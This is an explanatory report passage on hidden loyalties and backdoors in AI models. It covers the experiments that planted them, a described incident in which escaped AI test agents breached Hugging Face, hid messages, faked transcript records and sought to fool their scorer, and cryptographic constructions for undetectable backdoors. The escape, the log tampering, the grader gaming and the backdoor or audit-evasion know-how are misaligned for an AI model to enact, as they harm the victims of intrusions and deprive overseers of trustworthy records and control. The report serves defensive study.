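The sabotage that Tian's colleagues describe made models worse. A more ambitious insider could leave a model as capable as before but secretly change whom it serves. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warned in its 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI systems with hidden loyalties could pass them on to later generations of AI, until systems with those loyalties were working inside institutions like the military.

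Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a model as having a secret loyalty if somebody has deliberately made it advance the interests of a person or organisation, called the principal, without disclosing this to the model's operators, auditors or users. Their summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, classifies loyalties by how wide a range of situations triggers them and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do.

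An ordinary backdoor is narrow in both its trigger and its response. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned ran one command when they encountered one kind of file path. A coding agent with a broad loyalty to the head of a rival company, for example, would have no such rule. It might weaken a security check in one project, leave an awkward fact out of a report in another, and do nothing for a month because a reviewer was reading everything. Microsoft's trigger scanner works best when a trigger leads to a fixed response, so it would have little to detect. However, a model that acts on its loyalty in many situations also gives people more chances to notice a pattern.

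A pattern in a model's answers would not by itself prove that anyone planted it. In July 2025, people found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and arose because the model could identify its maker. An investigator who saw only the answers could not have distinguished this from a deliberately planted loyalty to Musk, and Kwon and colleagues' definition covers only deliberate loyalties.

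### What three levels of security could reveal

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares three levels of protection. Under Plan C, the lowest, a company only audits its trained models. Plan B adds a guarantee that nobody can swap a widely used model for one with different weights or hidden instructions. Plan A adds tamper-evident records of all the training data.

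| Security level | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plan C: audits | Suspicious behaviour in the model the auditors tested | A different model that someone put into service afterwards |
| Plan B: audits and no swapping | Suspicious behaviour in the model people actually use | A loyalty that stays hidden during the audit, and who planted it |
| Plan A: both, plus tamper-proof data records | Poisoned training examples and, if the records include their origin, who supplied them | Poison that looks harmless |

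Forethought suspects that the leading companies are at Plan C. At that stage, an insider's easiest attack is to fine-tune a disloyal copy of the model, or give it a secret prompt, and deploy that version in place of the one that passed its audit. This doesn't require poisoning any data. Tian's former colleagues allege something similar on a small scale. They say that the image generator he gave them to test, which he presented as his own project, was really PixArt, a freely available model, and that he secretly added the word "City" to every request so that its pictures would not match PixArt's. By their account, regular users noticed nothing until they inspected the system after he was caught.

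Plan B closes that route, so the loyalty has to be in the model that the auditors examine, but they still have to find it from the model alone. Forethought is particularly concerned about loyalties that are activated by a password. An insider could later slip the password into the company's code or the model's standing instructions. Without it, the auditors might see only an ordinary assistant. Forethought regards Plan B as a stopgap and expects it to become insufficient eventually.

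Under Plan A, the company can filter poisoned examples out before training, or keep all the examples and search them if an audit finds something odd. The records must be tamper-proof because the suspect may be one of the people who maintain them. To stop someone like the ByteDance saboteur, they would also need to cover the training code as well as the data, because most of the alterations his colleagues describe were to that code.

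### Planting a loyalty and looking for it

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first test models with a secret loyalty. They fine-tuned the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of the open model Qwen 2.5 to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views, and acting on them would benefit that politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even through violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

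The training set held 60,237 artificial conversations. In some, the model gave its harmful encouragement. In others, it refused, either because the user showed no such views or because a different politician would have benefited. These refusals taught the model when not to encourage the user. On new test conversations, the finished models encouraged the user in about 70 per cent of the cases where they were meant to. They also did so in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations without the extreme views and at most 1 per cent of those about another politician. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without the refusals wrongly encouraged the user in about a fifth of each kind.

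Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty without looking inside the models. Their five methods included asking the model directly and writing the start of an incriminating answer for it to complete. Auditors found nothing when they knew only that a model might have a hidden aim or a secret loyalty, or when they knew the situation in which the loyalty would appear. When they knew which politician it served, the best method exposed it in 10 per cent of attempts on the smallest model, 17 per cent on the middle one and 13 per cent on the largest.

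Each method had only 30 attempts per model at each level of knowledge, so a method that worked 10 per cent of the time would still fail all 30 in about one experiment in 24. But an automated auditor called Petri, which holds whole conversations with the model under test, did no better. Unless Petri was given both the politician and the situation, its scores for the loyal models were close to those for the untouched originals. Even when it was given both, the results were unclear, because the smallest untouched model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of audits.

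The loyalty is hard to detect partly because it rarely appears in unfamiliar conversations, which also makes it less useful to whoever planted it. When the researchers diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, to between 3 and 13 per cent of the training data, the loyalty still appeared in 55.5 to 64.5 per cent of their own test conversations. But it appeared in only 3 of 300 audits by Petri, which included audits with full knowledge. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better data could make it more reliable.

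Searching the training data worked better. For each diluted dataset, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. At a poisoned share of 12.5 per cent, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25 per cent it was three of five, and at 3.125 per cent one of three. Across the three samples, the monitor caught 9 of roughly 22 poisoned conversations and wrongly flagged 6 of roughly 278 clean ones. If those rates held for 100,000 conversations of which only 0.1 per cent were poisoned, it would raise

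100 × 9/22 ≈ 41 true alarms

99,900 × 6/278 ≈ 2,200 false alarms

The rates are rough, but one person could read that many conversations in a month or two, and a single clear example would be enough to start an investigation. This is a strong argument for Plan A. A loyalty may also leave more evidence than a simple backdoor does. When Lamerton and Roger trained the same model to say it loved the politician whenever it saw a fixed phrase, the backdoor worked every time with fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty took the full set of about 60,000.

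Monitoring is weakest against data that looks innocent. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites experiments in which one model picked up another's traits from training text even after filtering. Nobody has yet shown that a loyalty can spread this way, but if it could, a monitor that checks each conversation by its content would miss it.

### How feasible is this, and could a company find the insider?

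Lamerton and Roger's models are some way from the danger Forethought describes. They respond to one kind of situation in one kind of way, which makes them closer to a backdoor with a flexible trigger than to an agent that plans on someone's behalf. In their summary, Kwon and colleagues treat it as an open question whether current methods can produce such an agent. In January, Forethought guessed that behavioural tests could probably catch a secret loyalty at that time. The later experiment is evidence against this for narrow loyalties, but it did not test a model that pursues its principal's interests all the time, which should be easier to catch.

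*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* sets three conditions for a catastrophe: the training must produce the intended loyalty, the model must be able to conceal it, and the model must be capable enough and well enough placed to act on it. The essay considers the first condition to be nearly met and the second to be the least certain, since developers can read a model's written reasoning and restrict its private channels. It expects an attacker to wait until AI systems can do AI research by themselves, because a loyal model could then train the next one. A loyalty planted earlier might not survive later training.

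The essay also argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misaligned goals that arise by accident, partly because there are few suspects. It counts about 25 high-priority principals, such as senior officials and heads of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 if every insider with training access is included. Auditors could test for loyalty to each by name. Once a company has traced a loyalty to a researcher, it can dismiss that person and retrain the model, whereas an accidental flaw may return after retraining.

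The short list of names helps less than it might appear to. Auditors have to guess the situation as well as the principal, and Lamerton and Roger suggest something like 20 automated audits for each combination. With 100 candidate situations, that comes to

25 × 100 × 20 = 50,000 audits for the short list

2,000 × 100 × 20 = 4,000,000 audits for the long one

A company would have to repeat these checks for every new model. If it found a loyalty, it would learn who was supposed to benefit, which is a clue to who planted it but far from proof. For example, an employee might plant a loyalty to a foreign government for money, or a loyalty to a rival to embarrass that rival.

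Limited access makes attribution easier when the logs are sound, as the login records at ByteDance apparently were. Logs are less useful if the attacker has stolen an employee's credentials. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the release records would have pointed to two innocent engineers. Logs are also less useful against the people with the most power over them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* identifies state actors and AI companies' own leaders as the greatest concern, because they can reach the training systems and bypass the monitoring. Kwon and colleagues therefore want developers to verify everyone involved in the training process, including executives.

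## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

ByteDance could trace its saboteur in its own records because he had an employee's login. When an outsider broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the staff soon worked out most of what the intruder had done, but they learned who was responsible only after another company searched its own records.

Hugging Face hosts other people's models, stores datasets, runs small applications called Spaces, and publishes software packages and container images that developers build into their own products. Unlike a user who uploads a malicious model, someone who controlled Hugging Face's systems could alter a popular model under its real developer's name, or add malware to a package that many companies already use. The firm that builds the insurer's chatbot would download the altered file from the usual address and have no reason to suspect it.

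### From a malicious dataset to the internal clusters

The intruder turned out to be a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a test of models' ability to exploit software flaws. The agents had escaped the test's isolated environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at the AI safety group Redwood Research.

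In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives most of the following sequence, with times in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A malicious dataset makes a Hugging Face processing machine reveal internal credentials |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Another malicious dataset runs an agent's command on a processing machine |
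| 11–12 July | The agents gain administrator access to internal clusters (groups of linked machines) and copy private data |
| 13 July | The agents alter a private code repository; the last recorded action comes at 14:14, after Hugging Face cuts off their network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model ran it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
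| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | The two companies compare findings |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that the agents were its own |

The agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from their first command to administrator access in less than 13 hours, partly because of an ordinary permissions mistake. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, one stolen credential gave them access to several clusters because its account had far too many permissions.

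### How the two companies noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a system that uses a language model to sort through security alerts and highlight related ones. According to the account in noze, however, several monitoring tools raised alerts during the attack, but nobody gave them a high enough priority, so the staff were slow to connect them. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day.

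The staff must have understood that something was wrong by the time they cut off the agents' access. That puts an upper limit on the dwell time, counted from the first theft of internal credentials:

11 July, 04:38 to 13 July, 14:14 = 57 hours 36 minutes ≈ 2.4 days

The intrusion was far shorter than the ASUS and Notepad++ attacks, which lasted months, even though Hugging Face was a single chosen victim. But the agents were much more active than a careful spy would be. Investigators recovered 7,677 of their actions from 11 July alone, an average of more than five a minute.

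OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network scanning. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, OpenAI shut down a server that its agents had taken over, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed this kind of testing on 7 July. The alert that started its main investigation came six days after the intrusion ended.

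OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but it is easier to build a monitor for an attack after seeing it.

### Reconstructing 17,613 actions

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructs the attack from 17,613 recorded actions. According to its summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, staff pieced together these records by matching their own logs against some they had copied, while stopping the intrusion, from another company's machine that the agents had used as a base. With only their own logs, they would have known less, particularly about the 4,914 actions from 9 and 10 July, before the agents broke in.

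The staff used language models to analyse the logs because there was too much to read by hand. They began with commercial models, but the providers' safety systems blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on their own computers. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days and the stolen credentials stayed in-house.

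The agents had also split, compressed and encrypted many of their messages. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the messages. Missing the rest would have been dangerous, because a credential remains valid if nobody knows it was stolen.

### Checking for altered files

Hugging Face's staff checked the company's source code and automated build steps for unauthorised changes, and compared its published packages and container images with their expected checksums. According to noze, they found no unauthorised changes. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets connected with ExploitGym or a similar test, CyberGym. The agents read the database behind the dataset service but did not write to it.

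Checksums detect a change only if it was made after publication and the intruder couldn't also alter the list of expected values, so Hugging Face also needed to review the source code.

The evidence about the source code is less consistent. OpenAI reports that the agents altered a private repository and opened a draft proposal to change the code, which triggered an automated build. The change never reached a release, and the altered branch no longer exists. The finding that there were no unauthorised commits or branches therefore seems to describe what remained afterwards.

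As Dubach points out, an intruder may have had write access even if no unauthorised package is found. These agents did have write access, and the public files may have stayed clean only because altering them would not have helped the agents with their test.

### Matching two sets of records

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it could not say whether the agents used a commercial model with its restrictions removed or a model that anyone could download. The agents had left few of the usual clues. Investigators often link attacks through the servers and domain names that attackers rent, but these agents rented neither and passed commands through public text-sharing sites, similar services, and datasets on Hugging Face itself.

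Outsiders also could not have determined who was running the agents by identifying the model. About 5 per cent of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, so an outsider could have suspected any of its customers. Nearly all the others ran on an unreleased research model that outsiders had never used and could hardly have recognised.

The companies traced the intrusion to OpenAI almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the intruder had stolen them. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an internal OpenAI server. This was how OpenAI realised that it was responsible, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison,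 2026), and it announced this publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

It is unclear whether Hugging Face had recognised the server's name before then. Even if it had, the name would not have proved much, because a hacker who had broken into OpenAI first could have left the same trace. Hugging Face could establish what the intruder had done from its own evidence, but only OpenAI had the records to show that the agents came from its own test and that no hacker was using its machines.

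Attribution therefore came a week after the intrusion ended, and it is more certain than the attribution of the Notepad++ attack to Lotus Blossom. Few attackers contact the victim to report the stolen passwords, so this case does not show that attacks on one victim are easy to attribute.

### If OpenAI had kept silent

Hugging Face would still have had the server's name, the outside account and the list of datasets the agents had opened. Those datasets suggested that somebody was testing an AI model on ExploitGym or CyberGym. These clues would have made OpenAI an obvious company to question. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, which might have demanded OpenAI's records. But OpenAI could have said that it was another victim, and Hugging Face could not have disproved this from its own evidence.

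Outsiders might eventually have found more. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how independent researchers followed chains of links the agents had left on a public link shortener and decoded more than 80,000 pieces of code and data. One chain contained a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network, and another referred to OpenAI's internal package server. The links had been public for more than two months. Hugging Face recognised the contents but had not known about that list of links.

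However, the researchers already knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. They started looking because they had learned that OpenAI agents had also tried to use a product made by the researchers' own start-up. Without that knowledge, they would have had little reason to scan millions of shortened links, and the public evidence might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

An operator that cooperates still controls most of the evidence. Wijk and her co-investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it withheld nothing important beyond what they noted. To check whether they had the relevant agents' records, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the message-board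 activity. The test is sensible because missing agents would leave messages with no known author, but it would not detect missing agents if a company had removed their messages too.

The agents had also tampered with some of the records. Wijk and colleagues found faked commands or results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7 per cent). All the fakes they found were small tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its automated graders and monitors use. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. The outside investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the models in the attack. They are not confident that they would have noticed if it had deliberately misreported their contents.

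### What intent means when no person chose the target

The attack was targeted, but the agents selected Hugging Face themselves, without anyone at OpenAI deciding to attack it. They chose it because they inferred that it might hold material related to their test.

At first, both companies thought the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, which fits the datasets the agents opened. After studying the agents' written reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198.

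Hugging Face could not have discovered this motive from its logs, because the same files would have been useful for either purpose. The agents' written reasoning is more direct evidence of motive than investigators usually have for a human intruder, though it may not fully explain why a model acts. It also suggests that the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack joined in anyway.

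In law, what people intended usually matters most. Schneier asks why the United States has not charged OpenAI under its main computer-crime law, and compares the incident to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread out of control. One of his readers replied that prosecutors had proved intent in the Morris case, whereas OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness. If that is right, the important evidence is what OpenAI's employees knew and decided, such as the advice on 27 June to let the test continue, and the agents' reasoning would not settle whether the company was reckless.

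Schneier also suggests that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Until 20 July, Hugging Face had no firm basis for ruling out that such a model was responsible.

### A noisy intrusion and a quiet one

An attacker who broke into Hugging Face to harm one customer would not need to take thousands of actions. Changing a single file for that customer might be enough.

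The agents did something similar inside OpenAI. Starting on 9 July, they worked to replace a trusted container image in an internal store with their own version under the same name, and succeeded. Any machine that requested the image could then have received the altered version, though OpenAI found no evidence that one did. The alert on 19 July concerned unusual account activity, not the swapped image. Nobody appears to have run the altered image, so it caused no symptoms that could have exposed it.

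The table compares the checks that could expose the July intrusion with those that could expose one altered file.

| Check | The July intrusion | One altered file sent to one customer |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts for unusual activity | Exposed it within about 2.4 days | Could easily miss it, especially if the attacker used valid credentials |
| Review of source-code changes | Could expose the draft proposal | Would miss a change made during delivery |
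| Comparing stored files with expected checksums | Found no altered packages or images | Would expose a change to the stored file, but not one made during delivery |
| The customer comparing its copy with a published checksum | Would find nothing, since no public file had changed | Would expose the change unless the attacker also sent the customer a false checksum |

Hugging Face reviewed its code and files because it already knew about the intrusion. If an attacker went unnoticed, the company would have no reason to start a review. Customers would then have to check every download routinely, and those who used the model through a hosted service would have no file to check.

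## Backdoors that no feasible test of the model can find

A checksum does not protect a customer whose provider planted a backdoor before publishing the model. The customer has to examine the model itself, and cryptographers have proved that no feasible test can detect certain backdoors.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has kept back and finds it as accurate as promised. But the company has planted a backdoor that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The company can sell this service to applicants.

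### What "undetectable" means

In the formal definition, a backdoor consists of two programs. The first trains the model and also produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change an input slightly so that the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no feasible test can distinguish the resulting model from one that honest training would have produced. For every feasible test that outputs either "backdoored" or "clean",

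| P("backdoored" when the model is backdoored) − P("backdoored" when it is clean) | ≤ a negligible amount

A test is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security parameter that the company can raise by using longer keys. An amount is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n as n grows. Subtracting the second probability prevents a test from scoring well by raising the alarm every time. Watch the Weights, which flagged nearly everything, would score only 0.03 on the customer-service tasks.

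The definition has two versions, which differ in what the auditor can see. In the black-box version, the auditor can only send inputs and read the answers, like a bank that uses the model through an online service. In the white-box version, the auditor also has every weight and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that white-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because an auditor with the weights can run every black-box test and many others.

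### A trigger that only the provider can make

The first construction uses digital signatures, which software publishers such as ASUS also use to show that an update is theirs. The signer makes signatures with a private key, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. A signature is valid for only one message. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

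The company treats each loan application as three parts: most of the details (w), one bit that can state a desired answer (y), and some minor details with room for a signature (s). If M is the honest model, the backdoored model M′ works as follows:

M′(w, y, s) = the answer stated by y, if s is a valid signature on (w, y)

M′(w, y, s) = M(w, y, s), the normal answer, in all other cases

M′ contains the public key, and the company keeps the private one. To get an application approved, the company sets y to "approve", signs w and y together, and writes the signature into the minor details. An ordinary application has no valid signature there, so M′ gives the same output as M.

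This works for any classifier, because the company attaches the signature check to a finished model. The proof requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

A tester who can only send queries would have to find an input on which M′ and M differ, which means forging a signature. The chance of succeeding by luck is easiest to see in a simpler version, which Goldwasser and colleagues use as a warm-up. Instead of a signature, the input has to meet n secret yes-or-no conditions, and a random input meets all of them with probability 1 in 2ⁿ. Suppose n is 128 and the bank runs a billion random tests a second for a year:

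1,000,000,000 × 31,536,000 ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁶ tests

3.2 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 2¹²⁸ ≈ 9 × 10⁻²³

That is about one chance in ten billion trillion. If a million banks each tested the same model at this rate, the chance that any of them would find the trigger would still be about one in ten thousand trillion. Public scrutiny helped to expose the malicious files on Hugging Face, but here more testers would make almost no difference.

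In the simple version, anyone who reads the model's weights can work out the secret conditions and then trigger the backdoor at will. Signatures fix this flaw. An applicant who has bought one approval can resubmit the same application, but the signature will not be valid for a different one. Even a large collection of triggered applications would not help anyone produce a new one, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

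This backdoor is undetectable only in the black-box sense. Someone with the weights may recognise the signature check and discover the backdoor, though they still could not trigger it. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the construction to image classifiers and identifies the signature check's heavy computation as the main drawback. A client who can measure the model's running time might notice the extra computation.

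### Tampering only with the random numbers

The second construction is undetectable even to an auditor with the weights, but it applies to a much narrower class of models. These are networks trained with random Fourier features, a method from 2007. They have a single hidden layer, in which each unit computes

f(x) = cos(2π(g·x + b))

Here x is the input as a list of numbers, g is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, b is a random shift, and g·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training adjusts only the weight given to each unit, not g or b. The model outputs yes or no depending on whether the weighted sum of the units is positive or negative.

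The dishonest company chooses a secret list of numbers, k, and draws each g so that g·k is always very close to a whole number plus a half. It then trains the model exactly as agreed, on the agreed data. To reverse an answer, it adds k to the input. If g·k is N + ½, where N is a whole number, each unit now computes

cos(2π(g·x + b + N + ½)) = −cos(2π(g·x + b))

Adding whole turns leaves the cosine unchanged, and the extra half-turn reverses its sign. This happens in every unit, so the weighted sum also changes sign and a rejected application is approved. The proof assumes that the original sum was not too close to zero, because g·k is only approximately a whole number plus a half.

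The lists g look like ordinary random numbers to an auditor. The pattern appears only when the auditor multiplies them by k, which is hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any feasible way to distinguish these lists from honest ones would also solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. Earlier work showed that this problem is at least as hard as certain problems about short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof assumes that at least one of two such lattice problems is infeasible even for a quantum computer. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

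The result also undermines attempts to certify that a model is robust, meaning that no small change to an input can reverse the model's answer. Even if the agreed training method always produced robust models, the company could deliver one whose answer to any input could be reversed by a small change, and no feasible test would distinguish it from a robust model.

This backdoor is easy to copy, however, because anyone who sees an application before and after the company alters it can subtract one from the other to get k. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out a more basic weakness. An outsider without the key can efficiently find input changes that are even more effective than the company's, so the backdoor, though hidden, gives the company no special power.

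The 2022 paper has a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Its security depends on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), where the auditor must tell whether random data vary slightly more than they should along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

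Neither white-box proof covers a network in which training adjusts every layer, as it does in modern image and language models. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the initial random weights could survive that kind of training.

### Extensions to deeper networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to any network that the company obfuscates before delivery. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. The paper uses a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, no feasible test can reveal which one was obfuscated.

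The company converts its trained network into a circuit of logic gates, adds the backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and turns it back into a network. The backdoor uses a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short secret into a longer number that nobody can feasibly distinguish from a random one. The circuit stores this number (256 bits for a 128-bit secret) and activates the backdoor only if the input contains a secret that produces it.

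To see why this is undetectable, suppose the stored number were truly random instead. At most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers come from any secret, so the chance that this one does is at most

2¹²⁸ ÷ 2²⁵⁶ = 2⁻¹²⁸

If the company had stored a random number, the backdoor could almost certainly never activate. The circuit would behave exactly like a clean one, so after obfuscation nobody could tell them apart. Nobody can distinguish the number the company did store from a random one, so nobody can distinguish the backdoored circuit from a clean one either. The full construction for classifiers adds a signature check, which also makes the backdoor non-replicable.

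In a language model, the trigger has to be hidden in text. Kalavasis and colleagues assume there is a way to conceal bits in a prompt. In their example, certain words stand for 0 when spelled correctly and for 1 when they contain a typo, so a 128-bit secret would need 128 such words. When the prompt contains the right pattern, a second, malicious model produces the answers. The researchers leave open how to make this version of the backdoor non-replicable.

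The theorem covers language models, but not as companies deliver them today. It compares a backdoored obfuscated model with an obfuscated model that has no backdoor, so it applies only if the client accepts an obfuscated model instead of ordinary weights. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that a company could have a legitimate reason to obfuscate a model, such as protecting trade secrets, but indistinguishability obfuscation is still far too inefficient for practical use.

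In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes their backdoor as "unelicitable", meaning that no feasible search can make the model misbehave without the key, even with full access to the weights. The backdoor is not fully undetectable in the white-box sense, so an auditor with that access might still be able to tell that someone had tampered with the model.

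Two papers from 2026 extend the theory to deeper networks. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) take an ordinary trained image classifier and add a faint signal along a secret direction to some of the weights in its final layers. They then cover the signal with random noise. Distinguishing the result from a clean classifier with the same kind of noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

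On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the trigger worked 93.5 to 99.6 per cent of the time, depending on the type of network. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, three existing detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing. But the attack lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a client who knew the original classifier's accuracy might notice the larger drops. A client who has the original weights could see that someone had added noise to them, and the proof does not cover this case.

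Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result that is stronger in one respect, because their backdoor stays hidden, apart from a small statistical trace, even from an auditor with unlimited computing power. It works for deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed table of random numbers that compresses n inputs into m values, where m is smaller than n. The other layers must roughly preserve the distances between their inputs, and the original inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

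The company's key is a list of +1s and −1s, and the company draws the random table so that the first layer compresses this list almost to zero. Adding the key to any input therefore changes the input a lot but barely changes the output. In a system that compares faces, for example, the backdoor might make two very different pictures count as a match. An honestly drawn table also has lists like this, but nobody can feasibly find them. Even an investigator with unlimited computing power who found one would not know whether anyone had planted it.

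If the first layer compresses n inputs into m values, the small trace is at most about √(m/n), ignoring some smaller factors. With 10,000 inputs compressed into 100 values, this bound is √(100 ÷ 10,000) = 0.1, which is small but far from negligible in the cryptographic sense.

| Construction | Models it covers | What the auditor may see | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
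| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Cosine networks with one hidden layer that training leaves random | Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | ReLU networks with one random hidden layer | Weights and training data | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks and language models that even an honest company would obfuscate | Weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist; for language models, also a way to hide bits in text |
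| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers with added noise | Weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | Weights | Nothing, for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems, for keeping others from finding a key |

None of these white-box proofs covers a language model trained in the usual way and delivered as plain weights. Practical scanners catch some backdoors in such models, but nobody has proved that a backdoor in one could escape every feasible test, or that none could.

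### Retraining the model or adding noise

A client who can't find a backdoor might try to remove it with further training. Goldwasser and colleagues show how a company could prevent this in networks built from simple on-off units. The company combines three copies of the network and uses the majority answer. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, so the majority answer stays the same. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the result. Because that effect is always zero here, further training leaves the network and its backdoor unchanged.

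The protected network is about three times as large as the original. The protection would also be easy to spot, since further training would have no effect and anyone who looked at the weights would see three copies of the same network. A subtler backdoor might survive retraining without this protection. When Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored image classifiers, the trigger became less effective in some cases, but not consistently enough for a client to rely on. Training a new model from scratch on clean data would remove the backdoor, but the client hired the company to avoid that expense.

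Another option is smoothing, in which the client runs the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. This can disrupt a trigger that is small compared with the noise. But a company that knows how much noise the client will add can design a larger trigger, and adding more noise in response makes the model's ordinary answers worse.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

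*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that removes backdoors without detecting them. The paper compares this to washing one's hands without knowing whether they have germs on them. The method is based on work from the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a program for adding whole numbers (with results that wrap around at some limit, as on a clock) gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results. The u cancels out. Each of the three steps fails about 15 per cent of the time, so the procedure fails at most about 45 per cent of the time. If the user repeats it with many different values of u, the most common answer will almost certainly be right.

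The same idea works for a model that predicts a number, provided the true relationship is close to linear. Say the bank wants a credit score for an application that may contain a trigger. It generates two random applications that lie on a straight line with the suspicious one, scores both with the model, and extrapolates from those scores to estimate the suspicious application's score. Each of the two, taken alone, is a random application, so it is very unlikely to contain a trigger. The bank repeats this several times and takes the median estimate.

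This needs no new training data, and the number of queries does not depend on how many details an application has. The price is accuracy, because extending the line magnifies errors. To guarantee a score within a margin δ, the basic method needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs, where n is the number of details. With 100 details, the model has to be

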